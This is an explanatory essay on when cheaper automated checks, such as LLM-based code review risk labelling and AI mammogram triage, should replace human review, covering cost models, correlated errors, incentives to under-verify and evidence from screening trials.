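# When cheaper automated checks replace better human checks: the economics and the remaining risk

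## What it means to replace a human check with a partial automated one

Organisations that handle things in bulk usually check them for errors before accepting, publishing, paying for or using them. A programmer reads a colleague's code, a moderator looks at a post, a radiologist reads a scan, a bank analyst reviews a list of payments, and an inspector walks a stretch of railway track. Software can now do part of this work, often in minutes and for much less money, but it misses some of the errors it looks for and does not look for others at all. Replacing a person with such a partial automated check is mostly an economic decision. It saves wages and waiting time, and it changes how much risk remains, usually in ways that are hard to see from inside the organisation.

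In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel describes replacing some of its human code review with an automated check. Its largest shared code repository holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards, and receives more than 400 pull requests (proposed code changes, or PRs) in an average week. Each used to need a colleague's approval and waited an average of 29 hours between "ready for review" and merging. Now a language model reads each change, along with its title and description, and labels it high risk or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security, data integrity or infrastructure count as high risk and still need human review, as does any change that touches a hundred files or more. The software approves low-risk changes. Each assessment costs about five cents, and 58% of changes now merge with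 no human reviewer.

According to Vercel, the model estimates how much damage a change could do rather than looking for bugs, so a stylesheet edit with a mistake in it can get the same label as one without. The human approval it replaced was sometimes a weak check too. Over half of the earlier approvals came without a comment, and 18% came within five minutes.

### Counting what gets through

The detection rate of a check is the share of real errors that it flags. Medical researchers call this sensitivity, and software researchers call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the check wrongly flags. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. Coverage is the kinds of error a check looks for and the share of items it examines. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, 2015), a study of software that scans code for bugs, separates coverage from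 recall because a scanner may have no detector for some kinds of bug, such as design flaws, which it lacks the context to find.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 code changes contain an error. A careful colleague would find 40 of the 50. A scanner checks for kinds of error that account for 30 of the 50, and finds 25 of those. The table uses these illustrative figures. Its last column assumes that the colleague reads only the changes the scanner flags, and reads them as well as they would if they were reading every change.

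| | Colleague checks everything | Scanner checks alone | Colleague checks only what the scanner flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items a person examines | 1,000 | 0 | 120 |
| Real errors found, out of 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Sound items wrongly flagged, out of 950 | 19 | 95 | 2 |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 25 | 30 |

Residual risk is the expected harm from errors that pass every check still in place. If each missed error costs $1,000, the residual risk is $10,000 with the colleague and $25,000 with the scanner alone. But errors rarely all cost the same. Of the 25 that the scanner misses, 20 are of kinds it is not built to detect, so tuning its existing detectors will not catch them. The scanner may be a bargain if those 20 are mostly typing mistakes in help pages, but if they are design mistakes in the payment system,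 the $25,000 estimate is far too low.

### The forms displacement takes

Displacement is a fall in human checking caused by the introduction of an automated check. In *Comparative accuracy*, Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) distinguish three roles for a new medical test. It can replace an existing test, come before it as triage, or come after it as an add-on. The scheme applies well to other fields, but it describes what a test's designers intend, and human checking can also shrink without anyone intending it.

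In the simplest case, the automated check fully replaces the human one. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews some code changes and merges them with no person involved. Some of these changes come from fixed scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places. Engineers vet the script once, and after that neither a person nor an AI reviewer reads the individual edits.

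Where two people check each item independently, a machine may replace one of them. The remaining person still checks every item and may catch errors the machine misses. How much protection remains depends on how strongly their errors are correlated, meaning how much they tend to miss the same items. In the example above, if a colleague and the scanner both checked all 1,000 changes and their misses were unrelated, they would together miss 5 errors. If the colleague already found everything the scanner finds, they would miss 10, and the scanner would add nothing. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that when a flag from either test is enough, the pair detects most if each tends to catch what the other misses. Studies that measure each test separately cannot show whether the two tests miss the same items.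 Two human checkers may also tend to miss the same errors, so the original pair may have caught fewer than their separate detection rates suggest.

In triage, an automated check determines which items people examine, how closely, or in what order. Bossuyt and colleagues' example is the Ottawa ankle rules, a short bedside checklist. Patients whom the checklist clears do not need an X-ray. A triage test may be less accurate than the test it precedes, since its purpose is to reduce use of the more expensive test. Vercel's arrangement is triage by risk, and so is much of Meta's. For code that people write, only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk can qualify for lighter review at Meta by default. An author whose change passes the automated checks can ship it at once and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, no colleague has to read it.

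An organisation can also keep the human check but do it less often. A railway that mounts measuring equipment on its trains might send inspectors out on foot half as often. They would still catch the same share of defects on each inspection, but a defect that only they would notice would have longer to grow.

In the last form, nobody decides to replace the human check. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduces a team of AI agents that comment on code changes but leave approval to a person. The agents formally add to the human check, but they may also weaken it. A reviewer who knows that the agents have been through a change may read it less carefully, because of the tendency to rely on a machine's output that psychologists call automation bias. Or a manager may not replace a reviewer who leaves. In either case, the rules and the organisation chart would stay the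 same. Automated checks are also not always fast and nearly free. An agent review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25, several hundred times the price of Vercel's risk label, but it examines the change in much more depth.

### The limit on flag-only triage

When people see only what the machine flags, the whole system cannot detect more errors than the machine does. If the machine detects a share *m* of the errors and the person recognises a share *h* of those correctly flagged, the system detects *m* × *h*. In the table that is 50% × 80%, or 40%. Replacing the colleague with someone who never makes a mistake would raise the figure only to 50%. Training the reviewers, paying them more or giving them more time cannot raise it further, because the other 25 errors never reach them. Fanshawe and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a miss by a poor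 first test means the second test is not used, however good it is.

Under this arrangement, the person does reduce false alarms, from 95 to 2 in the example. This matters a lot where a false alarm means a biopsy or a frozen bank account. It can also make the system look more accurate to the people who run it, because they see the false alarms but not the misses.

The limit is higher if people also check some of the unflagged items. Developers at Vercel, for example, can still ask for a review of any change, so reviews there aren't strictly limited to flagged changes. A limit of 50% is also a loss only if people were finding more than that before. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled rapid COVID-19 tests used before the more accurate laboratory test. When laboratory capacity was short, triage led to more identified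 cases because the laboratory tests went to the people most likely to need them. The same applies to code. If the colleague has time for only 120 of the 1,000 changes and picks them at random, those changes will contain about six errors, and the colleague will find about five. If the scanner chooses the 120, the colleague finds 20.

### Was the human check better, and was anyone doing it?

When we say that a cheap automated check replaces a better human one, we assume, perhaps wrongly, that the human check was better and that people were actually doing it.

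The safety researcher Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, distinguishes work-as-imagined, people's assumptions about how a job should go, from work-as-done. The two differ most when the people who write the procedures are far from the people who follow them and get little feedback. For checking, work-as-done is the actual baseline, the human checking that took place before automation, whatever the manual required. Bossuyt and colleagues describe the same difficulty in hospitals, where guidelines may describe the existing series of tests but practice can vary so much that researchers have to choose what to compare a new test with.

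Code review shows how hard the baseline is to measure. Vercel, with its uncommented approvals, calls the old mandatory review "theater". Anthropic reports that only 16% of its own code changes received substantive comments before its tool arrived, and that its customers describe many reviews as skims. These figures are consistent with a weak baseline but don't prove one, because most changes are sound and a careful reader may have nothing to write about them. The colleague in the table reads all 1,000 changes properly and makes no comment on 941 of them. Adams and colleagues also note that authors keep to higher standards when they know a peer will look, an effect that comment counts don't measure.

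Even within one organisation, a human check can be better than an automated one at catching some kinds of error and worse at catching others. A person may understand that a change defeats the purpose of the feature but miss a wrong character on line 900. Any comparison therefore has to consider each kind of error separately and weight it by the damage it causes.

### What people check in four fields

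In software, human reviewers and automated scanners look for bugs and security holes before a change goes live, and the reviewers also judge design and readability. Engineers can often undo a bad change quickly, although a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Written policy usually requires review, but it's unclear how closely reviewers read the changes.

Content moderators check posts, images and videos against the law and a platform's own rules. They can miss violations or remove acceptable content, and reasonable people disagree about many cases. Most posts go up without anyone at the company having looked at them, so an automated filter often has no human check to replace. *Targeted test evaluation*, a guide to designing diagnostic studies, puts this situation in a separate category, the "new test".

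Radiologists examine scans for signs of disease. A miss delays treatment, and a false alarm sends a healthy person for more tests. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so the human baseline is unusually well defined. Biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the errors.

Financial firms compare customers with sanctions lists, monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and verify what loan applicants tell them. Transaction monitoring is commonly designed as flag-only triage, in which analysts investigate only the transactions that software flags. Nobody knows how much laundering goes unflagged, so estimates of the detection rate are largely guesswork.

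### What each kind of evidence can show

Trials come closest to answering the question directly. In the paired design that Bossuyt and colleagues describe, the same patients undergo the old test, the new test and a reference test that establishes whether they have the disease. A cheaper version for triage follows up only patients whom the triage test clears and the existing test does not, because the new arrangement would miss any disease in these patients. This version cannot find disease that both tests miss. A randomised trial assigns patients to one arrangement or the other. It can show how practitioners behave once the new test is in place and what happens to the patients, which a paired accuracy study may not.

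Tests on known errors run a scanner on programs whose bugs the testers have already located. According to Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, an ideal set of programs would be large, realistic and completely documented, but no set has more than two of these properties. Artificial programs are plentiful and documented but simpler than real ones. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, add that artificial sets pair each flawed program with a sound one, whereas flaws in real code are much rarer. Warnings therefore look much more useful on artificial sets than on real code. About one in five of the flags from the scanner in the table is correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, five in six would be correct on a set of 1,000 items of which half were flawed.

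Deployment records cover many real items, but they include only the errors somebody noticed, and the organisation usually chose which items skipped the human check. Meta's system selects changes with low predicted risk, so these changes should fail less often than the rest even if the automated review has no effect. Adams and colleagues therefore call their estimates observational.

Enforcement files are often the best evidence of the actual baseline, because regulators and courts can obtain staffing figures, internal messages and software settings that outsiders would not otherwise see. But these files cover failures and don't count the firms that ran similar arrangements without trouble.

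Economic models use error rates, capacities and costs from other sources to calculate when replacing a human check is worthwhile. This helps identify which input the decision depends on most. If the human detection rate comes from the procedure manual but reviewers were skimming, the model will overstate what the organisation loses by replacing them.

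## Economic models of when replacement pays

The basic model of when to check something comes from manufacturing. In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming asked whether a factory should inspect the parts it buys. Suppose a share *p* of the parts are defective, inspecting one costs *k₁*, and repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs *k₂*. Skipping inspection then costs *p* × *k₂* per part on average, so the factory should inspect every part if *p* is greater than *k₁*/*k₂*, and none if it is smaller. The price of a replacement part doesn't affect the choice, because the factory has to replace bad parts either way.

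SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) reproduces two of Deming's examples. A television maker spent $0.30 testing each integrated circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix in the finished set, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were bad, but the company tested every circuit and wasted nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would break even if 0.05% of transactions had mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best by checking every transaction.

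Under this rule, a factory should inspect either every item or none. Each inspection costs *k₁* and saves *p* × *k₂* on average, so if one is worth doing, they all are. This remains true when inspectors make mistakes, as long as the items and the mistakes are independent of each other. It stops being true when the result of one inspection helps predict the next. If bad parts come in bad batches, for example, it makes sense to inspect a few and then decide about the rest. The rule also depends on a stable defect rate, so a factory that stops inspecting still has to sample enough parts to know that the rate hasn't changed.

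Deming assumes that a factory tests every finished product before shipping it, so it finds every bad part, and that the factory pays for the repair itself. These assumptions often fail for code, posts and payments. A security hole, for example, may never be found, and if it is, customers may bear most of the cost.

### Checks that miss some errors

Deming's rule extends easily to a check that misses things:

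*Expected cost per item = price of the check + (defect rate × miss rate × harm) + cost of false alarms*

Suppose that 1% of items are defective and each missed defect causes $10,000 of harm. A human check costs $20 and catches 90% of defects, while an automated check costs $0.20 and catches 60%. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The table ignores false alarms.

| | Price of checking | Errors missed | Expected harm | Total cost per item |
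|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 100% | $100 | $100.00 |
| Tool only | $0.20 | 40% | $40 | $40.20 |
| Person only | $20.00 | 10% | $10 | $30.00 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | $20.20 | 4% | $4 | $24.20 |

Replacing the person with the tool is a mistake here, because it saves $19.80 on checking but adds $30 of harm. The tool already costs only a hundredth as much as the person, so making it free would barely help. If its detection rate rose to just above 70%, still below the person's, the tool alone would be cheaper than the person alone once harm is counted. Using the current tool alongside the person is already worthwhile, since it adds $0.20 in cost and prevents $6 of harm.

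The answer also depends on how much harm an error does. If the harm is below $6,600, the tool alone is cheaper than the person alone. At $1,000, the person costs $21 per item, the tool $4.20 and the two together $20.60. This is the economic case for triage by risk, as at Vercel. The risk labels don't have to be very accurate if the worst case is mild. Suppose an error would do $1,000 of harm in most of the items labelled low risk, but $10,000 in some. About half the items would have to be mislabelled before it paid to add a person to read them all. If an error in a mislabelled item could do $1 million of harm, one mislabelled item in 220 would be enough.

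False alarms can easily cost more than the tool. If the tool flags 10% of sound items and each false alarm costs $50 to sort out, that adds $4.95 per item, about 25 times the tool's price.

The formula uses a single miss rate, but people's performance varies. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems*, a model of where to place inspection stations on a production line, distinguishes inspectors with known, constant error rates from "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random. Variation matters most when the miss rate rises and falls with the defect rate. Suppose that on quiet days 0.5% of items are defective and a reviewer misses 5% of the defects, while on busy days 1.5% are defective and the reviewer misses 15%. If half of the items arrive on each kind of day, the average defect rate is still 1% and the average miss rate is still 10%,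 but the expected harm is $12.50 per item rather than $10, because the reviewer misses a larger share of defects on the days when defects are more common.

### Who pays for the errors that get through

The table counts all the harm, whoever suffers it. An organisation choosing between checks may count only the part it pays for, through refunds, fines, lost customers or repairs. If it bears a share *s* of the harm, the person costs it $20 + $10*s* per item and the tool costs it $0.20 + $40*s*. The two costs are equal when *s* is 66%. Below that share, the tool is cheaper for the organisation, even though its total cost, including harm to others, is $10.20 more per item.

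The threshold is lower for an organisation that could keep both the automated and the human check. Such an organisation would drop the human check only if it bore less than about 56% of the harm.

| Share of harm borne | Person only | Tool only | Both | Cheapest for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30.00 | $40.20 | $24.20 | Both |
| 60% | $26.00 | $24.20 | $22.60 | Both |
| 50% | $25.00 | $20.20 | $22.20 | Tool only |
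| 10% | $21.00 | $4.20 | $20.60 | Tool only |

If the organisation bears 50% of the losses from missed errors, dropping the human checker saves it $2 per item and costs everyone else $18. Managers can make this choice without being careless or dishonest if they compare only the costs that reach them. The organisation's share is also hard to observe, and managers may underestimate it if complaints arrive late or go to another department.

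The automated check that saves $2 resembles what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a "so-so technology", a machine that is just good enough to displace workers but does little to raise productivity. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model as a race between displacement, in which machines take over tasks, and reinstatement, in which new tasks appear that people do better. A large productivity gain can soften displacement by making people richer and raising demand for the work that remains, but a so-so technology brings little of that gain. In the 50% case, the organisation eliminates $20 of human work per item to save $2, and the gain is negative once the harm to others is included.

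### When people were not checking much

So far the person has checked every item and caught 90% of the errors. Replacement looks much better if that isn't what was happening.

Suppose there are only enough people to check one item in ten, chosen at random. They catch 90% of the errors in that tenth, or 9% of all errors. The tool checks every item and catches 60% of all errors. Expected cost is $93 per item with the people and $40.20 with the tool. The tool is less accurate, but it prevents more than six times as much harm because it checks every item. In this example, people would have to check more than 85% of the items to bring the expected cost below the tool's.

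Skimming has a similar effect. If the organisation pays $20 per item but hurried reviewers catch less than about 80% of the errors, they are no longer worth their wages, even though a reviewer near that threshold is still much better than the tool.

This is the best argument for replacement. It doesn't depend on the tool being particularly good, but it does require evidence about the actual baseline. It also supports introducing the tool rather than removing the people. With the tool in place, having a person check a randomly chosen item costs $20 and prevents another $36 of harm, if the person's misses are independent of the tool's. An organisation that bears all the harm should therefore keep its few reviewers and ideally assign them the riskiest items.

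### When both checks miss the same errors

The $24.20 figure for using both checks depends on the person catching 90% of the errors the tool misses. The person may well catch fewer, because some errors are hard for anyone to see, and these will make up a larger share of what the tool misses. In the table below, the person always catches 90% of all errors and the tool always catches 60%, so only the overlap between their misses changes.

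| Share of the tool's misses that the person also misses | Errors that both miss | Cost with both | Saving compared with the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 4% | $24.20 | $5.80 |
| 15% | 6% | $26.20 | $3.80 |
| 20% | 8% | $28.20 | $1.80 |
| 25% | 10% | $30.20 | –$0.20 |

In the last row, the tool misses everything that the person misses, so adding it to the person's check catches nothing extra. Neither detection rate changes from row to row, so an organisation can find out which row it is in only by testing both checks on the same items. If the person instead caught everything that the tool missed, the total cost would be only $20.20.

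Correlated errors also weaken the case for keeping the person. The person prevents $36 of harm per item beyond what the tool prevents when their misses are independent, but only $30 in the last row. An organisation that bears all the harm would still pay $20 per item for that, but one that bears less than two-thirds of it would drop the person.

### Who can say yes, and who can say no

The results of using two checks together also depend on how they are arranged. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme arrangements of screeners who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener accepts it. In a polyarchy, any one screener can accept a project, even if another has rejected it. With equally competent screeners, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects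 more good ones.

Suppose a person wrongly rejects 2% of sound items, an automated tool wrongly rejects 10%, and their errors are independent.

| | Both must accept (hierarchy) | Either can accept (polyarchy) |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items accepted | 4% | 46% |
| Sound items rejected | 11.8% | 0.2% |

Flag-only triage is a polyarchy, because an item gets through if either the tool doesn't flag it or a person reviews the flag and decides the item is fine. Vercel's system has the same structure, since either the software or a colleague can approve a change for merging. An organisation that moves from requiring both a person and a tool to approve each item to letting the tool approve items alone, with a person reviewing the rest, keeps both checks but lets through more than eleven times as many errors.

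The polyarchy can still be the right choice. If the person examines only the items that the tool hasn't settled, the hierarchy costs $22.10 per item and the polyarchy $48.30, before counting the cost of rejecting sound items. The polyarchy is cheaper overall if rejecting a sound item costs more than about $230. A cost that high is unlikely for a code change that the author can resubmit, but plausible for a loan application from a good customer.

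*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, in which a project needs a set number of votes. It examined how large each kind of organisation should be when every evaluation costs money. A committee's designer must also choose how many votes to require. Automation makes extra votes very cheap, so an organisation could run five tools and reject any item that three of them flag. How much it gains depends on whether the tools tend to make the same mistakes.

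### When production becomes cheaper than checking

The models above take the number of items as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu ask what happens if AI agents can produce work at almost no cost but checking that work doesn't get cheaper at the same rate.

They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest. In the core model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify a task is

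*wage of the verifier × time until the result shows whether the work was good ÷ stock of human experience*

A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years to become obvious. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as a cost because somebody remains responsible for the outcome during it, even if the checking took only an hour. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often foresee how work will turn out.

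Firms automate a task when automation costs less than a person's wage. They can afford to verify it when verification costs less than their verification budget, the most they are willing to spend on verification. These two conditions give four regimes.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

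Most of the paper is about the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms can automate tasks but can't afford to check the results. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will use agents for these tasks anyway, and that errors will build up unseen.

The paper proves four propositions about this core model. The first is that as computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate rises to 100%, while human experience limits the share that people can verify. The second is about experience, which people in the model gain through routine work or simulated practice and lose at a constant rate. If automation halves the time that people spend on routine work and nothing replaces it, their experience eventually halves too, and the cost of verification doubles. (Gan and Gan have a separate model of how much skill people retain.) The third is that agents drift away from what people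 intended unless people keep spending time steering and checking them. The fourth is that three kinds of policy can increase the share of work that people verify, or at least not reduce it: liability rules that raise verification budgets, more practice for human experts, and tools that reveal problems sooner.

### Why markets may check too little

Catalini and colleagues also argue that firms will spend too little on verification, for much the same reason as the organisation that bears half the harm. In their model, a firm sets its verification budget to minimise its total spending on checking and unverified failures. How much it pays for those failures depends on a "priced liability wedge", the extent to which they cost the firm money. As the wedge approaches zero, so does the firm's incentive to check. They add that one firm's checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that help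 other firms, but the firm isn't paid for this benefit.

Competition can make this worse if buyers can't see how well a seller checked its work. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. In the worked example, suppose that buyers bear all the harm, and that half the sellers use both checks while the other half use only the tool. An item from a careful seller carries $4 of expected harm and one from a careless seller carries $40. Buyers who can't tell them apart will expect $22 of harm from either and reduce what they pay by that amount. A careful seller then spends $20 more per item than its careless rivals but gets the same price, so it switches to using only the tool. Once the other careful sellers do the same, every item carries $40 of expected harm. Buyers would have paid up to $36 extra for a well-checked item, which costs only $20 extra to supply,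 if they could have recognised one.

Catalini and colleagues suggest remedies including strict liability, compulsory insurance and tamper-proof records of how work was produced and checked. They expect some firms to start guaranteeing results, selling a promise of compensation along with the work. That would help with the lemons problem, because a seller who checks badly can't afford to offer a cheap guarantee.

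The paper presents these extensions as sketches, without the same standing as its four propositions, and leaves the full formal treatment for a later version. It gives mathematical conditions for the firm's choice of budget and for the underprovision of checking, mostly in footnotes, but describes the lemons problem only in words.

### Using AI to check AI

Catalini and colleagues think that using a second AI system when human checking is too expensive is a trap. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from MIT's business school, Catalini says the result is a false sense of confidence, because two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. In the model, AI verification becomes almost free as computing power grows, so firms appear to be verifying more and more. But drift speeds up by a factor they call the correlation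 penalty and assume to be much larger than one.

The paper assumes that penalty rather than deriving it or estimating it from data, and the whole argument depends on its size. In the worked example, adding a second tool with the same price and detection rate as the first would bring the cost down to $16.40 per item if their misses were independent, which is cheaper than any arrangement that includes the person. If the two tools missed exactly the same errors, the cost would be $40.40, because the second tool would catch nothing the first had missed.

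The break-even point between these extremes is fairly low. Two tools cost less than one tool and a person if the second tool catches just over 40% of the errors the first missed. If the first tool is a language model, a second copy of it might not catch that many, but a type checker, which finds errors in code by applying fixed rules, might easily do so for some kinds of error. The warning therefore makes sense for checkers that closely resemble the system they are checking, but the economic model doesn't justify applying it to every automated check.

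### Objections to the model

The main result, that automation will outpace verification, follows largely from how the paper models its two costs. Computing power appears in the formula for automation but not in the core formula for verification. Catalini and colleagues do allow better monitoring tools to shorten the wait for results, which would lower the cost of verification. If those tools improved as quickly as the agents did, the gap wouldn't have to grow. Whether they will is an empirical question that the propositions can't settle.

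The bottleneck in human verification also follows partly from the paper's definitions. When a form of verification becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automated test for something reviewers used to look for, the paper reclassifies it as ordinary production. The human verification that remains is scarce by definition. This makes the theory harder to test, since any success in automating checks changes what is classed as human verification instead of counting as evidence against the bottleneck.

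For decisions about replacing human checks, a bigger problem is that the model treats verification as all or nothing, depending on whether people can afford it. It can't represent a $0.20 check that catches 60% of errors, or a reviewer who skims. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) lets a worker choose any level of effort for checking an AI system's output, from none to full, and the cost of checking can rise more and more steeply with effort. When it does, a quick look may be better than either a thorough review or no review.

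Catalini and colleagues' measure of productive output also counts unverified work as worth nothing, which is too harsh. In the worked example, 99% of items are sound before checking. If each sound item is worth $500 and defective ones are worth nothing, 1,000 unchecked items bring in $495,000 and do $100,000 of harm. Checking them would be better, but producing them unchecked is still better than not producing them.

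The formula for verification costs works poorly for medicine. It can take years to learn whether a radiologist was right to call a mammogram clear, so the formula assigns a very high verification cost to reading mammograms. But many European screening programmes use a second reading, which is useful before the outcome is known.

The model's measure of the gap between automation and verification can also understate the risk. It subtracts the share of tasks that people can afford to verify from the share that are cheap to automate. Suppose that each share is 60% but only half of the automated tasks are among the verifiable ones. The gap is then zero, and the model predicts no drift, even though half of the automated tasks are too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still use the measure in their equation for drift.

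The paper also gives experience opposite effects in different sections. In the core model, more experience makes verification cheaper. In a later section, it makes verification more expensive, because experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency. Both could be true if, for instance, the core model describes changes over time and the later section describes differences between professions. But if the later relationship held for the economy as a whole, losing experienced people would make verification cheaper, and the argument about disappearing junior jobs would no longer work as it stands.

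Farsight, a magazine that interviewed Catalini, describes the paper as an economic model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations. The paper's historical examples belong more to the warning than to the model. It cites the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading helped drive buyers out of the US stock market within minutes, and the failure of Zillow's home-buying business, whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses. Both were expensive failures of automated systems, but the examples don't include a measure of how many errors a human check would have caught, which is required to use the cost formula.

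## Breast-screening trials in which AI replaces a radiologist's reading

To compare a human check with an automated one, an organisation needs to know how many errors each misses. Breast screening is one of the few fields where both figures are available, because hospitals keep the images and each reader's decision, and can find out years later which women developed cancer. Researchers have used such records and large trials to study what happens when software does some of the reading.

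### Double reading and arbitration

In most European screening programmes, two specialists, usually radiologists, read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Programmes handle disagreements differently. In Córdoba, Spain, the programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. British centres use arbitration, in which further readers make the final decision. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall, even when both agree.

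Under Córdoba's rule, a mammogram counts as normal only if both readers judge it normal, which makes the rule a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. This catches more cancers and raises more false alarms. Arbitrators remove many of the false alarms, but they also clear a few women who have cancer.

Double reading takes a lot of skilled labour, and Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%. A programme that can't staff the second reading may have to choose between using software and letting a backlog build up.

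### Interval cancers

Looking only at the cancers a programme found doesn't reveal how many it missed. In the British records, the two original readers between them flagged 100% of the cancers found at screening, because a cancer counts as found at screening only if at least one of them flagged it.

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, are a better guide. They are found outside the screening programme, often through symptoms, so the count doesn't depend on the judgement of the radiologists or the software under test. They also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found by screening, as *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes, so they represent much of the harm that a missed cancer can do.

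Only some interval cancers were missed at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged 17% to be clear misses, found no sign of cancer in 41%, and found slight signs, of varying suspicion, in the rest. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* found that 12.9% were misses in a British group, and cites a figure of about 20% for the UK programme as a whole. Counting interval cancers also leaves out slow-growing cancers that a reader misses and the next round of screening finds. The count is still the best measure available, especially in a randomised trial, where both groups should have about the same number of unavoidable cases.

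### MASAI: one reader for most exams

MASAI, a Swedish study, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI.

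In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that one radiologist read the exams that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists could also see the software's marks on suspicious areas. The number of readings fell by 44%, which implies that roughly 12% of exams had two readers. The largest possible reduction was 50%, because a radiologist still read every exam.

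Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse than double reading. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI-supported method reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

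A 20% margin on interval cancers could also allow a much larger percentage rise in missed cancers. ecancer cites estimates that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, which would be 19 to 28 of the 93 in the control group. An 18% rise in interval cancers would mean about 17 more, and if all of these were visible on the earlier images, misses would have risen by 60% to 90%. The trial's best estimate is that there were fewer interval cancers with AI, but the interval-cancer result alone doesn't rule out a substantial increase in misses.

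Other results make such an increase less likely. Screening found 80.5% of all known cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

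Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, 338 against 262, rather than from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, so the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may be cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treating those would not have helped. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening round would be better evidence.

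MASAI removed the second reader from most exams and gave the remaining reader software support on the riskier ones, so its results apply to the two changes together. A programme that used the software's risk scores to cut readings but didn't show radiologists its marks might do worse.

### AITIC: no reader for most exams

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports on AITIC, a trial in Córdoba. AITIC also used Transpara, but went further by treating exams with scores from 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The 31,301 women had either ordinary mammograms or tomosynthesis, which builds up an image of the breast in thin layers.

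This was a paired trial, so radiologists also read every exam in the usual way, without AI, and no woman's result depended on the software alone. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that no person reads | 0 | 19,917 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
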